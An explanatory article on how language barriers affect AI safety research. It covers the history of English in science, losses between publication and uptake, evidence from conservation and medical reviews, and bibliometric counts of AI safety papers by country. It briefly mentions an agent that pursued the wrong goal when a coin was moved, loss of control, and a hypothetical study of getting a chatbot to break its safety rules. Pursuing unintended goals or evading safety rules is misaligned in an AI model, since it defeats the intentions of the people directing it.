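# Language barriers and the geography of AI safety research

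## How AI safety came to be discussed mainly in English

AI safety is research and policy work on preventing serious harm from artificial intelligence (AI) systems, including accidents, misuse and loss of human control. Universities, AI companies, government institutes and small charities do this work, and most of what circulates widely is in English. People also write about AI risk in Chinese, French, German, Japanese and other languages, and some of that work never appears in English. Whether English readers miss anything important depends partly on how much of it there is and partly on whether someone has already made the same points in English.

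Researchers disagree about what counts as AI safety. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence that grew out of the 2023 government summit at Bletchley Park, defines an AI system as safe if it is unlikely to cause harm, whether through malicious misuse or malfunction. It treats security separately, as resilience to technical interference such as cyberattacks. *What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) examines the simplest definition of the field, which includes any project that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI, and argues that safety researchers and organisations often talk as if something narrower were true. In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) worry about one narrower view, which treats AI safety as a project about human extinction. They reviewed 383 papers, mostly peer-reviewed, and the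 largest group dealt with noisy data and outliers. The choice of definition affects any count of AI safety papers by language, since a Korean paper on image classifiers that fail in fog is AI safety under the broad definition but ordinary engineering under the narrow one.

Alignment means making an AI system pursue the goals and values its developers or users intend. Bengio and colleagues describe an experiment in which alignment failed. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place, but when they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. Loss of control means that people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. Even a single English document can define the threshold for it in two ways. The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report* uses the phrase "no clear path to regaining control", while the definition that *AI Loss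 of Control Incident Management* (2026) takes from the same report requires that regaining control be extremely costly or impossible, so a translator has to decide whether the two mean the same thing.

Existential risk is the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Ough's *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute* traces the concept to the institute, a research centre at the University of Oxford that closed in April 2024 after 19 years.

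### From three languages of science to one

English had become the main language of science well before anyone founded an AI safety organisation. In The World's *How did English become the language of science?* (2014), the historian Michael Gordin estimated that before the First World War scientists published about a third of their work in each of English, French and German, with variation by field. Scientific American's *Book Review* of his history *Scientific Babel* puts German ahead of English by 1910. Gordin explained in Humanities' *Impertinent Questions with Michael D. Gordin* (2015) that most researchers of the period could write in one of the three languages and read at least one other.

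Gordin explains what happened next mainly by the decline of German. After 1918 Belgian, French and British scientists shut their German and Austrian colleagues out of conferences and journals. New governing bodies, such as the International Union of Pure and Applied Chemistry, adopted English and French as their only official languages, although German had been the leading language of chemistry. In the United States, 23 states restricted the use of German, in some cases including teaching it to young children. The Supreme Court struck the laws down in 1923, but foreign-language teaching had already collapsed, and a generation of American scientists grew up reading little besides English. The Nazis then exiled or murdered German-Jewish scientists and cut German universities off from foreign students. After 1945 the United States was the centre of research, and English became the working language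 of science.

The last part of the shift to English was quick. English accounted for about half of scientific publishing in 1960, according to a review of Gordin's book in Prospect, and accounts for over 90 per cent now. The German pharmacology journal *Naunyn–Schmiedeberg's Archives of Pharmacology* shows how an editorial policy could bring about such a shift. *Bibliometric analysis of Naunyn–Schmiedeberg's Archives of Pharmacology (1947–1974)* counts five English articles in 1967 and 164 in 1973. The journal made English mandatory in 1973, according to *The Schmiedeberg Medal of the German Society for Experimental and Clinical Pharmacology*.

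Medical publishing has shrunk in some languages other than English and grown in others. Pascual-Leone, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *The language of all medical publications and spine publications*, counted entries in PubMed, a database of medical research. Between 1988 and 2019, annual output fell by 48 per cent in German, 59 per cent in French and 77 per cent in Japanese, but rose by 228 per cent in Chinese, 209 per cent in Portuguese and 48 per cent in Spanish. As they point out, PubMed favours prominent English-language journals, so it probably understates how much is published elsewhere. AI safety may not resemble medicine in this respect, but if it does, German researchers are likely to publish in English, while Chinese researchers have a large and growing literature in their own language to publish in.

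In an essay for History News Network, Gordin explains why a single language looks efficient. Students spend less time on grammar, and there are fewer of the disputes over who discovered something first that arise when results are published in different languages. AI safety has had that convenience from the beginning.

### An English-speaking field from the start

Most of the early warnings that the field now cites were written in English. Samuel Butler imagined the rise of machines in his 1872 novel *Erewhon*, and Alan Turing cited it when he raised the possibility of machines taking control. In a 1960 essay quoted in Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety*, the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned that more capable machines would bring "the dominance of the machine" nearer. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of AI safety* adds I. J. Good, Vernor Vinge and Bill Joy for the decades before 2000.

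A series of mailing lists and blogs turned scattered warnings into a field. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of the rationality community* dates the first message on SL4, a list about superintelligent AI and existential risk, to February 2000, and the founding of what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute to July of that year. The economist Robin Hanson started the blog Overcoming Bias in 2006, and the forum LessWrong developed out of it. According to the history on LessWrong, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had created SL4, found that he could not make enough progress on AI safety alone and began teaching the reasoning skills he thought the work needed, partly to find and train researchers. The forum therefore also served to recruit researchers, and people joined by reading and writing many long, argumentative essays in English. Such essays are harder for a second-language reader than a technical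 paper with equations and a standard layout.

*Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* describes how AI safety grew into a community with its own career advice, forecasting and prize competitions. It opens with an undergraduate at a US university who joins a student group, reads *Superintelligence* (Nick Bostrom's book on the dangers of machines more intelligent than people), follows the forums and ends up building language models at a technology company. In the early years, a similar student in Osaka or Lyon would have had to find the forums and argue on them in English.

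The institutions were also in Britain and the United States. *A genealogy of AI safety*, a history assembled from 323 dated events, begins with the Future of Humanity Institute in 2005 and moves through the London company DeepMind, a Cambridge centre on existential risk, Stuart Russell's centre at Berkeley, and the American laboratories OpenAI and Anthropic. One American donor, Open Philanthropy, dominated early funding and gave OpenAI $30 million in a single grant in 2017. Governments became heavily involved around 2023. The history gives amounts for two British government bodies ($159 million and $74 million), Canada ($36.5 million), the US National Science Foundation ($20 million) and Australia ($19.7 million). All four countries work in English, Canada in French as well. The history's compiler warns that its event counts reflect how much was collected rather than how much happened. A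 grant announced only in Chinese or Japanese would be easy to overlook, so the history may somewhat overstate the concentration in English-speaking countries.

Researchers worried about existential risk built their own intellectual ecosystem outside academia, as Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* puts it. This separation also makes the language barrier worse. In *AI safety*, a statistical survey of the literature, Juric, Sandic and Brcic (2020) observed that a considerable share of the interesting ideas appeared only in preprints, blogs and blog comments, which made the ideas harder to share and more likely to be reinvented. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh call LessWrong and its sister site, the AI Alignment Forum, central platforms for certain communities, but left both out of their review because the posts were not peer reviewed. Even a researcher in Seoul who reads English well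 would miss these posts if they searched only journals.

### Three meanings of "geography"

Claims about whether AI safety is an Anglophone field often confuse three things: the country where researchers work, the language they publish in and the language in which they test AI models. For example, a group at Tsinghua University in Beijing might publish a paper in English on how to get an English-language chatbot to break its safety rules. The paper would count as Chinese by country but English by language, and readers of English would not need a translation. Because the experiment used English prompts, it would not show how the chatbot treats people who write to it in Chinese. If an engineer in London published an essay in Chinese about Chinese prompts, it would count towards Britain's total, although most of her colleagues in London could not read it.

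AI safety research written in English by people from non-English-speaking countries is easy to find. Juric and colleagues work at the University of Zagreb and wrote their survey in English. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) is also in English, though its more than 100 contributors came from 13 countries and included people from Tsinghua, Fudan University, Shanghai AI Lab, Alibaba, Huawei and the Japanese and Korean AI safety institutes. The *International AI Safety Report* had an advisory panel nominated by over 30 countries and international organisations, but it was published in English and its secretariat was in Britain and Quebec.

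Such documents are good evidence that people from many countries take part in an English-language discussion, but weak evidence about the papers, books, reports and essays that people publish only in their own language, where that is not English. Contributors who can spend months on an English draft were presumably the most likely to get their ideas into English anyway. For the same reason, each country's share of papers cannot show how much English readers miss.

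### Six stages between an idea and an English reader

An idea developed in a language other than English enters English-language research only if someone writes it down, a database indexes it, a reader finds it, someone translates it, the reader understands it, and people use it in their own work. Ideas can be lost at each step, for different reasons.

Some AI safety research is never published, including research in English. Juric and colleagues mention that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute withheld most of its research for security reasons.

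Indexing a publication means including it in a database, where searches and counts can find it. The share of indexed articles that are in English varies widely between databases. *Evaluating the Linguistic Coverage of OpenAlex* (2024) checked the language labels in OpenAlex, an open catalogue of research, and estimated that 68 per cent of its articles are in English. In Web of Science, an older and more selective index, the figure is 96.4 per cent. The paper also found about twice as many Chinese articles in OpenAlex as the labels indicated, and almost three times as many Russian ones. Searches filtered by language can therefore miss articles that are in the catalogue.

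Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh searched titles, abstracts and keywords in the Web of Science and Scopus databases for AI terms together with words beginning "safe", "robust" or "align". The search is sensible, but it can find a Chinese article only if the database record has an English title, abstract or keywords containing those words.

In the *Humanities* interview, Gordin gives an example from chemistry of work that passed every earlier stage but failed at translation and understanding. Dmitri Mendeleev worked out his periodic table in Russian in 1869 and asked a colleague to translate a one-page abstract into German. The colleague passed the job to a graduate student, who lost the central claim by translating the Russian for "periodic" as *stufenweise*, "gradual". The German chemist Lothar Meyer, who could not read the Russian original, concluded from the abstract that Mendeleev had come close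 but had not seen that the system was periodic, and said so in print.

Losses of this kind compound from one stage to the next. The table uses invented rates to show the arithmetic, starting with 1,000 ideas in another language and 1,000 in English. Each rate is the share of ideas reaching a stage that survive it.

| Stage | Other language: invented pass rate | Ideas left | English: invented pass rate | Ideas left |
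|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written down | 90% | 900 | 95% | 950 |
| Indexed | 70% | 630 | 90% | 855 |
| Found | 80% | 504 | 80% | 684 |
| Translated | 60% | 302 | 100% | 684 |
| Understood | 90% | 272 | 95% | 650 |
| Taken up | 50% | 136 | 50% | 325 |

Every rate in the second column is at least one half, yet only 136 in 1,000 non-English ideas get through all the stages. Only 325 in 1,000 English ideas get through, so the language barrier accounts for 189 of the 864 non-English ideas lost. Perfect translation would raise 136 to 227, still well short of 325, because the rest of the gap arises at other stages, above all at indexing. With real rates, the order of importance could easily differ. Researchers in other sciences have measured some of the stages, but for AI safety most of the rates are still guesses.

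The model makes two crude assumptions that matter: that ideas are interchangeable and that each has a single route. An important idea may attract a translator sooner than a dull one, and people often reach the same idea separately. If an idea arises independently in English and another language, its chance of arriving by at least one route is 1 − (1 − 0.136) × (1 − 0.325), or about 42 per cent, compared with 14 per cent for the home-language version alone.

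### The English-counterpart test

That second route is why it matters whether a home-language idea has an English counterpart, meaning an earlier or independent statement of the same idea in English. In Mendeleev's case, German chemists did not lose the idea of periodicity when the abstract garbled it, because Meyer already understood it, but Mendeleev nearly lost the credit.

Applying the test requires knowing three things. The first is who states the idea: a lone essayist, a well-known scientist, a company or a ministry. A blog post by one engineer in Shanghai is not evidence of what "China thinks", while a ministry's standard may matter to foreigners even if it says nothing new. The second is whether the idea already has a counterpart in English. A warning in German or Japanese that capable machines might come to dominate people has had one since Wiener's essay at the latest. The third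 is when, if ever, the idea itself reached English in a version full enough to state the claim. A title and a two-line abstract would not count, and a faithful translation that appears ten years late still leaves English readers without the idea for those ten years.

Whether an idea has an English counterpart depends heavily on how much detail is used to describe it. Nearly every idea in any language has one if it is described only as "AI could escape human control", but none does if the description includes the author's own examples. The useful level is the specific claim, such as a particular mechanism by which control might fail or a particular rule for preventing it. Much English writing on AI safety is in forum posts and comment threads that the indexes do not cover, so failing to find a counterpart is weaker evidence than finding one.

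## What is lost when reviews read only English

Evidence synthesis is the systematic collection and summary of all the studies on a question. Reviewers follow a written protocol, search several databases and screen hundreds or thousands of titles, so their reviews are a good place to look for the effects of a language barrier. If they overlook a study in Portuguese, a researcher doing a quick search will almost certainly overlook it too.

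Most review teams include very little evidence in languages other than English. *What Difference Does Language Make?* (Vu, Rigg and colleagues, 2025) cites an assessment of 250 systematic reviews in PubMed. Of these, 34 per cent explicitly excluded other languages, and another 32 per cent did not mention language but included only English studies. The remaining 34 per cent reported no language restriction, but only about one in five of them included any study in another language. Environmental reviews are similar. According to *Spanish-language text classification for environmental evidence synthesis using multilingual pre-trained models*, over 60 per cent of the reviews in the journal *Environmental Evidence* used only English searches. In the global assessments by IPBES, the intergovernmental platform on biodiversity, only 4 per cent of the evidence was in another language.

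Reviewers sometimes restrict their reviews to English even when they know where the missing studies are likely to be. *Essential Oils and Plant-Derived Volatile Compounds in the Treatment of Oral Candidiasis*, a review from November 2026, found eight trials, five of them from Iran. It accepted only English publications and did not search the Iranian databases SID and Magiran, which it describes as an important limitation. *Digital Physical Exercise Interventions for Cognitive Functions in Older Adults*, from August 2026, reports a similar limitation regarding China.

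### How much conservation research is out of reach

The best measurements come from biodiversity conservation. For *Languages Are Still a Major Barrier to Global Science*, Amano, González-Varo and Sutherland (2016) searched Google Scholar for "biodiversity" and "conservation" in 16 languages and counted the documents from 2014. Of 75,513 results, 35.6 per cent were not in English. Spanish had 9,520, Portuguese 7,800, simplified Chinese 4,540 and French 2,290, and the other 11 languages together had 2,763. The paper lists Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk as one of its two affiliations, so people close to the study of AI risk have had this result available for ten years.

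Amano and colleagues also checked a sample of 95 Spanish documents for an English title or abstract, which an English keyword search needs, and found that 46 (48 per cent) had neither. In a sample of 80 Japanese documents, 28 (35 per cent) had neither. More than half of the 46 Spanish documents were journal articles, books or theses.

If the Spanish rate held for every language, an English keyword search would miss 0.356 × 0.48, or about 17 per cent, of all the conservation documents. At the Japanese rate, it would miss 0.356 × 0.35, or about 12 per cent. Searches can also miss papers that have English titles. When the first author searched Google Scholar for the English titles of six of his own peer-reviewed papers in Japanese, it did not return four of them.

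A later study suggests that the true figure could be lower. For *Growth of non-English-language literature on biodiversity conservation*, Chowdhury, Gonzalez and colleagues (2022) searched Google Scholar, Web of Science, Scopus and a set of national databases, and asked native speakers to examine samples of the 2018 results. Only about 20 per cent of the non-English articles lacked both an English title and an English abstract. Among relevant, peer-reviewed articles from Google Scholar, the average was 39 per cent. The last column of the table multiplies each rate by the 35.6 per cent from 2014. The results are rough because the samples come from different years.

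| Who checked | Sample | No English title or abstract | Share of all documents out of reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amano and colleagues | Spanish documents, 2014 | 48% | 17% |
| Amano and colleagues | Japanese documents, 2014 | 35% | 12% |
| Chowdhury and colleagues | Peer-reviewed articles on Google Scholar, 15 languages, 2018 | 39% | 14% |
| Chowdhury and colleagues | All sampled articles, 15 languages, 2018 | 20% | 7% |

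The 35.6 per cent figure is uncertain. The native speakers judged that only 66 per cent of Google Scholar's non-English results were about conservation. They did not check the English results in the same way, so the real non-English share could be lower or about the same.

The choice of database matters at least as much as titles and abstracts. Chowdhury and colleagues found 803 Chinese-language articles in Scopus and 11,148 in the Chinese database CNKI. Across all non-English languages, Scopus returned less than a twentieth as many articles as Google Scholar, and Web of Science returned less than a ninth as many. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh used Scopus and Web of Science for their review of AI safety.

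### Whether the missing papers are worth reading

In *Tapping into non-English-language science for the conservation of global biodiversity*, Amano, Berdejo-Espinola and colleagues (2021) looked only for studies that test whether a conservation measure works, because a count of all documents would not show how many are useful. They recruited 38 native speakers of 16 languages other than English, who scanned the titles and abstracts of all 419,679 papers in 326 journals. The searchers found 1,234 eligible studies, compared with 4,412 in English that met the same criteria. Someone who read only English would therefore miss 22 per cent of these studies.

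The missing studies were also about different places. Amano and colleagues divided the map into two-degree squares and found English studies in 952 of them. The non-English studies covered another 238, a gain of 25 per cent. They also covered 217 bird species that no English study had, a gain of 32 per cent, although the gains for mammals (9 per cent) and amphibians (5 per cent) were much smaller.

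The searchers screened about 340 papers for each one they kept, and the extra evidence was often weak. In 10 of the 16 languages, the studies were significantly more likely than English ones to use less robust designs, such as measuring a population only after the intervention, with no comparison. Spanish and Portuguese studies were about as robust as English ones. A weak study can still be the best one available. Someone deciding whether to relocate endangered Blakiston's fish owls would want to see the Japanese study of relocating them, whatever its design.

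### Is non-English science dying out?

Anyone who looked only at medical databases would think that nearly all research is published in English. *Open access for the non-English-speaking world* (Fung, 2008) reports that the non-English share of new articles in MEDLINE, the main component of PubMed, fell from 47 per cent in 1966 to 10 per cent in 2000. *Medical research production in native languages* (Hamad, Jaradat and colleagues, 2024) counted over 36 million PubMed records in December 2023, 86.5 per cent of them in English. PubMed had nine records in Hindi, which has 345 million native speakers, and 1,915 in Icelandic, which has about 300,000.

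Broader databases show the opposite trend. Pradier, Céspedes and Larivière (2025) found in *A smack of all neighbouring languages* that the English share of publications in the Dimensions database fell from 93.9 per cent in 1990 to 85.5 per cent in 2023, mainly because of growth in Indonesian, Portuguese and Spanish. Some of the change reflects better indexing of journals that already existed. In conservation, Chowdhury and colleagues found that annual output rose significantly between 1980 and 2018 in 12 of the 15 non-English languages they tracked. Chinese is harder to judge because its presence in PubMed has declined over the past decade, but Hamad and colleagues suggest that researchers in China are turning to Chinese databases instead.

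Authors are writing more in other languages, but they still cite almost nothing except English documents. Pradier and colleagues examined nearly 1.5 billion references and found that 98.9 per cent were to English documents. Even in the countries that publish least in English, such as Indonesia and Brazil, the figure was at least 92 per cent. Missing data on non-English citations probably inflates these numbers, though hardly by enough to change the conclusion.

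### Successful results go to English journals

Medical researchers have known since the 1990s that authors do not choose the language of a paper at random, so a review that reads only English misses some evidence and sees a skewed sample of the whole. *Language bias in randomised controlled trials published in English and German* (Egger, Zellweger-Zähner and colleagues, 1997) compared 40 pairs of trial reports, one in each language, by the same first author and from about the same time. The main result was statistically significant in 62 per cent of the English reports and 35 per cent of the German ones, although the trials were of similar quality. A significant result raised the odds of publication in English by a factor of 3.75, but with only 40 pairs the plausible range ran from 1.25 to 11.3.

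German doctors have since largely stopped publishing trials in German, but Chinese doctors still publish in Chinese. In *Assessment of Language and Indexing Biases Among Chinese-Sponsored Randomized Clinical Trials*, Jia, Huang and colleagues (2020) used trial registries, which list trials whether or not they succeed, to find 470 that had led to a journal article. Of the trials with positive results, 85 per cent appeared in English, compared with 62 per cent of those with negative results. English-language databases indexed less than a quarter of the articles in Chinese, and were also more likely to include positive trials.

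Adding non-English trials to a review can correct one bias but introduce another. Agnes Dechartres and colleagues compared trials from 698 meta-analyses (statistical summaries that pool the results of several studies) and found that trials in other languages reported larger treatment effects than trials in English (Medical Xpress, 2018). Small or careless trials tend to overstate effects, which may explain some of the difference.

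### Medical reviews that barely change

The strongest evidence against searching for studies in other languages comes from Germany. In *Searching for non-English literature may be unnecessary for German HTA Reports*, Hausner, Sturtz and colleagues (2025) re-examined 70 reports by the German agency that assesses medical treatments. The reports drew on 2,328 publications, 126 of them not in English. Removing those 126 changed the conclusions of only 4 reports. The 10 publications responsible, seven in Chinese and three in German, all had a high risk of bias.

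Other medical studies also found that leaving out non-English papers usually does not change a review's findings. Hausner and colleagues cite a 2021 review by Dobrescu and colleagues in which a restriction to English changed the statistical significance of 23 of 259 meta-analyses, or 9 per cent. Nussbaumer-Streit, Klerings and colleagues, in *Excluding non-English publications from evidence-syntheses did not change conclusions*, removed the non-English studies from 59 randomly chosen reviews by the medical network Cochrane and found that the conclusions stayed the same. According to *Chinese journals*, a guide for epidemiologists, a 1995 study of 36 meta-analyses found only one that would have reached a different conclusion if it had included the papers excluded because of their language.

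There are two reasons not to take this as a general rule. First, most of these researchers could only remove studies that a review had already found. Jia and colleagues point out that such reviews mostly rely on English-language databases, so their non-English studies are the few that those databases index. The German reports probably have the same weakness, since Hausner's team could look up the language of nearly all the publications in MEDLINE or Embase, two of the databases where Jia's team found few Chinese articles.

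The second is that the results depend on how much English evidence is left. In the German reports, conclusions usually held because several studies of the same outcome agreed. Conclusions changed for 13 outcomes, and for 12 of those no usable data remained. For the other, one English and one German study disagreed about whether a motorised device for exercising the shoulder after surgery reduced pain. Without the German study, the device appeared to work.

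Hausner and colleagues make an exception for treatments that are available only in certain countries. GRADE Working Group (2021), summarising the review by Dobrescu and colleagues, notes a larger effect in complementary and alternative medicine, perhaps because more of that research is in other languages. Since September 2018 the German agency has searched for publications in both English and German, so it would still find three of the ten publications that mattered.

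The evidence from ecology is less reassuring, but there is much less of it. Konno, Akasaka and colleagues (2020), in *Ignoring non-English-language studies may bias ecological meta-analyses*, found only four meta-analyses with enough studies in both English and Japanese to compare. In two of the four, leaving out the Japanese-language studies considerably changed the average effect, and even its direction. In one of the four, on abandoned rice fields, 25 of the 31 studies were in Japanese.

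Konno and colleagues suggest why medicine and ecology differ. Medical reviewers usually want the average effect of a treatment on one species, under controlled conditions. Ecologists compare many species and habitats, and they choose which language to publish in partly by subject. A paper on a local bird goes to a local journal, whatever its results, so reviewers who read only English miss particular subjects.

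### Seven months for the bird flu findings

Sometimes the loss is a single fact that people need quickly. In January 2004, during an outbreak of H5N1 bird flu that killed 26 people in Vietnam and Thailand, Chinese researchers reported in a Chinese veterinary journal that the virus had infected pigs. Pigs can also carry human flu, so the two viruses could exchange genes and produce one that spreads easily between people. Cyranoski (2004) reported in *Bird flu data languish in Chinese journals* that neither the World Health Organization nor the UN Food and Agriculture Organization knew of the results when they appeared. The findings became widely known only on 20 August, when Chen Hualan, one of the researchers, presented them at a symposium in Beijing. A second paper, published in May, had also gone unnoticed.

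China's agriculture ministry replied that the findings had been public since the start of the year, while the Food and Agriculture Organization said it had received no official report, according to CIDRAP's *China confirms avian flu in pigs, but clarification needed* (2004). Both statements could be true, because the paper was public but the officials who needed it could not easily find or read it.

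An English counterpart was unlikely here because a scientist in Geneva could have discovered the periodic table independently, but not the infection of particular pigs in south-east China.

### How far the findings apply to AI safety

Technical AI safety research is closer to medicine than to conservation. A training method that makes a model less likely to deceive its users in Shenzhen should do the same in Toronto, given the same model and data. Researchers in other countries also have strong reasons to publish such work in English, even though it takes them longer. In the study by Pradier and colleagues, almost all publications in the natural sciences and engineering were in English. The estimate that 17 per cent of documents are out of reach is therefore probably much too high for technical papers, and any important method that first appeared in Korean or Russian would have a good chance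 of having an English counterpart later.

A fact can hold everywhere and still be known only because someone studied a particular thing, such as the temperatures one frog species tolerates. *AmphiTherm*, a database of these tolerances, took 11.3 per cent of its data from non-English publications, including figures for 23 species from seven papers in traditional Chinese. The equivalent in AI safety would be a test of a system used mainly in one country, such as a Japanese care robot or a Korean tutoring app. The German exception for locally available treatments fits this case well.

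The medical results are also less reassuring for a young field. German reviewers could miss a study without much harm because they usually had several others on the same outcome, but there may be only one or two studies of a newly discovered failure in AI systems. A meta-analysis also estimates an average, which one missing study seldom changes much. People who survey AI risk, however, often want to know whether anyone has described a particular way of losing control of a system, and a single paper can be enough to settle that.

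It is harder to say whether AI researchers also send their successes to English journals and their failures to local-language ones. They plausibly have an incentive to do so, because a defence that works makes a better conference paper than one that does not, and a failed attempt may appear only as a chapter of a master's thesis in Chinese. But machine learning has no equivalent of the trial registries that let Jia's team list studies regardless of outcome. Egger's design would be easier to copy. Someone could take researchers who publish in both Chinese and English, pair each researcher's Chinese and English papers by date, and count how often the proposed method beats the alternatives in each language.

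Incident reports are the part of the AI safety literature most like the bird flu papers. If a hospital in Osaka reported in Japanese that a diagnostic system had failed in a new way, a hospital in Leeds with the same system would need to know within days. An English paper on the general problem two years later would be of little use. *AI-mediated translation presents two possible futures for academic publishing* (Amano, Bowker and Burton-Jones, 2025) describes a future in which scientists everywhere read and write in their own languages with the help of AI. Translation software could translate the Leeds hospital's search terms as well as the report, but someone there would still have to think of searching a Japanese database.

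Research on policy and social harm depends much more on local evidence. A study of how a welfare agency's software treats claimants is about one country's law, records and officials, much as a conservation study is about one wetland. The closest comparison is a pair of reviews by Vu and colleagues on how climate change affects the health of outdoor workers in Asian cities. One covered studies in English and the other studies in Vietnamese, with the same criteria as far as the databases allowed. They included 18 English studies and 8 Vietnamese ones. The English studies recommended city-wide or national measures, such as limits on heat exposure. The Vietnamese studies focused on the workplace, with advice on protective equipment and shift length, and covered a wider range of illnesses.

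Neither literature was better in every respect. The English studies covered women and migrants more fully, while the Vietnamese ones gave little coverage to informal workers, who make up 68.5 per cent of the country's workforce. Vu and colleagues attribute some of the difference to politics, since self-censorship is common in Vietnam and authors avoid open criticism of the government. Writing on AI policy under similar constraints would have similar gaps, which translation would not fill. The comparison is small, and it cannot separate the effect of language from that of geography, because the English studies ranged across Asia while the Vietnamese ones were almost all about Vietnam. In educational technology, a field closer to AI, Bedenlier (2025) warns in *Evidence syntheses in educational technology research* that reviewers often use language to decide which studies to include, and that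 this influences the content and scope of their reviews.

Philosophy resembles conservation for a different reason, which is that philosophers publish and read in their own languages far more than engineers do. According to Pradier and colleagues, journals that publish wholly or partly in languages other than English make up nearly 40 per cent of those in the social sciences and humanities, and little more than 20 per cent in medicine, the natural sciences and engineering. In French journals in the social sciences and humanities, the median share of references to English works is barely above half. Even in Canada, where nearly every academic can read English, French-language journals make up about 10 per cent of journals in the social sciences and humanities and 3 per cent in health and the natural sciences, according to *Diamond open access and open infrastructures* (2024). A debate can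 develop for years in such journals without an English reader noticing. But an argument about whether a machine can have interests does not depend on local evidence, so someone in Oxford could think of the same argument as someone writing in French, and the English-counterpart test may show that a parallel debate took place in English.

An average for the whole of AI safety would hide these differences. Suppose that a quarter of the literature is about local facts or belongs to a local debate, and that people who read only English miss 17 per cent of that quarter, as in the Spanish conservation sample, and 2 per cent of the rest. Apart from the 17 per cent, these numbers are invented. The overall loss would be about 6 per cent, but nearly three quarters of it would fall on the local literature. A review team with only one native speaker of Chinese would probably learn more by having them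 read ministry reports and law journals than machine learning papers.

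## How AI safety papers are counted by country

Claims that one country leads in AI safety research usually rest on bibliometrics, which measures research by counting publications, authors, languages and citations. One of the largest counts comes from the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a data project at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. ETO credits the United States with 11,829 AI safety articles from 2019 to 2024, China with 6,772, Germany with 2,588, France with 1,159 and Japan with 931. It counts only articles with an English title or abstract, so its figures cover only the research that an English keyword search could in principle find.

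### From 280 million articles to 56,000

The count starts from the Merged Academic Corpus, a collection of more than 280 million journal articles, preprints and working papers. According to ETO's *Documentation* for the corpus, the records come from five services: The Lens, OpenAlex, Semantic Scholar, Papers with Code and the preprint server arXiv. Several services often list the same article, so software looks for duplicates. It does this mostly by matching records that share either two of four fields (title, abstract, reference list and DOI, the permanent identifier that publishers assign) or one of those fields plus the year or the authors' surnames. An article with a Chinese title in one service and an English title in another is harder to match and may remain in the corpus twice.

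A model then uses the title and abstract to classify each article as about AI or not. ETO trained the model on arXiv papers, which authors and editors label by subject. ETO runs it only on articles from 2010 or later that have an English title or abstract.

A second model picks out the AI safety articles. There was no authoritative list of such articles to train it on, so ETO wrote a broad definition of AI safety that covers robustness, unwanted bias, explainability, value alignment and misspecification, which means giving a system a goal that differs from what its designers want. Staff read the titles and abstracts of 2,806 articles and marked each as relevant or not. Other researchers used the same definition to mark 256 of them independently, and agreed 75 per cent of the time.

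Nearly 3,000 hand-labelled articles are too few to train a good model, so ETO added 15,000 unlabelled AI articles and wrote 83 rules to label them roughly. Sixty-nine rules checked for particular words, patterns or dates, and 14 used clusters of articles with similar titles. ETO trained the final model on these rough labels. When ETO checked the model against human judgements, 73.1 per cent of the articles it labelled as AI safety were about AI safety, and it found 79.8 per cent of the articles that people had judged to be about AI safety.

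If these rates hold for the whole count of about 56,000 articles, about 15,000 of them are not about AI safety, and the model missed about 10,000 that are. These errors partly cancel in the total, and correcting them would lower it to about 51,000. They may not cancel within each country's count, and the 15,000 wrongly included articles are three times the gap between the United States and China.

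ETO applies the language restriction last. Its *Documentation* for the Research Almanac, the website that publishes the counts, explains that ETO removes every article with neither an English title nor an English abstract. An article written in Chinese can therefore count as "English-language" if its journal printed an English abstract. The restriction removes few articles at this stage, because the AI model was never run on articles without English text.

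Researchers who use ETO's labels elsewhere have the same gap in their data. ETO also publishes the labels for OpenAlex, and its *Documentation* for that dataset explains that a work with no English title or abstract gets a blank instead of a "no". Anyone who counts only the positive labels will exclude an unexamined Chinese paper on loss of control, just as they would exclude a paper on crop yields.

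ETO credits each article to every country where at least one author's organisation is based. A paper by two authors in Texas and one in Tokyo adds one to the American total and one to the Japanese total. A Japanese researcher at the University of Texas counts toward the American total.

Articles with no information about where the authors work stay in the worldwide total but count for no country, which lowers every country's share. The ten countries with the most articles have 31,796 between them, even with joint papers counted more than once, so more than 40 per cent of the articles have no known author in any of the ten. Some of these come from other countries, but missing data probably explains many of them, since 21 per cent of the articles in the corpus have no author information.

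### The ranking for 2019–2024

The Almanac also ranks countries by how many of their articles are among the most-cited 10% each year. The last column of the table shows these articles as a share of each country's total.

| Country | Articles | Share of all articles | Growth, 2019–2024 | Most-cited articles | Share of most-cited articles | Share of the country's articles that are most-cited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
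| United States | 11,829 | 21% | 66% | 1,643 | 30% | 13.9% |
| China | 6,772 | 12% | 365% | 916 | 16% | 13.5% |
| Germany | 2,588 | 5% | 139% | 264 | 5% | 10.2% |
| United Kingdom | 2,471 | 4% | 119% | 313 | 6% | 12.7% |
| India | 2,327 | 4% | 1,481% | 100 | 2% | 4.3% |
| Canada | 1,486 | 3% | 137% | 209 | 4% | 14.1% |
| Australia | 1,186 | 2% | 177% | 230 | 4% | 19.4% |
| France | 1,159 | 2% | 109% | 99 or fewer | – | 8.5% or less |
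| Italy | 1,047 | 2% | 176% | 100 | 2% | 9.6% |
| Japan | 931 | 2% | 130% | 99 or fewer | – | 10.6% or less |

France and Japan drop out of the top ten for most-cited articles, and Singapore (165) and South Korea (99) take their places. The order below second place is unreliable because the model is wrong about more than a quarter of the articles it selects and some of the gaps between countries are small. Only 117 articles separate Germany from Britain, and 27 separate Australia from France.

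### How many missing Chinese articles would matter

The United States' 11,829 articles are 21 per cent of the total, so the total is about 56,000. The published percentages are rounded, but together they put it between about 55,000 and 57,500. China has 5,057 fewer articles than the United States. If ETO had missed that many Chinese articles, and none had an American co-author, each country would have about 19 per cent of some 61,000 articles. The missing articles would then make up 43 per cent of China's output.

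ETO does not estimate how many articles it leaves out, but it describes them as a significant amount of research and warns readers to take special care with the figures for China. It attributes the gap to Chinese policies that have made it difficult to obtain data on Chinese-language publications. Earlier versions of the corpus covered these publications better, but ETO and many other organisations outside China have since lost access.

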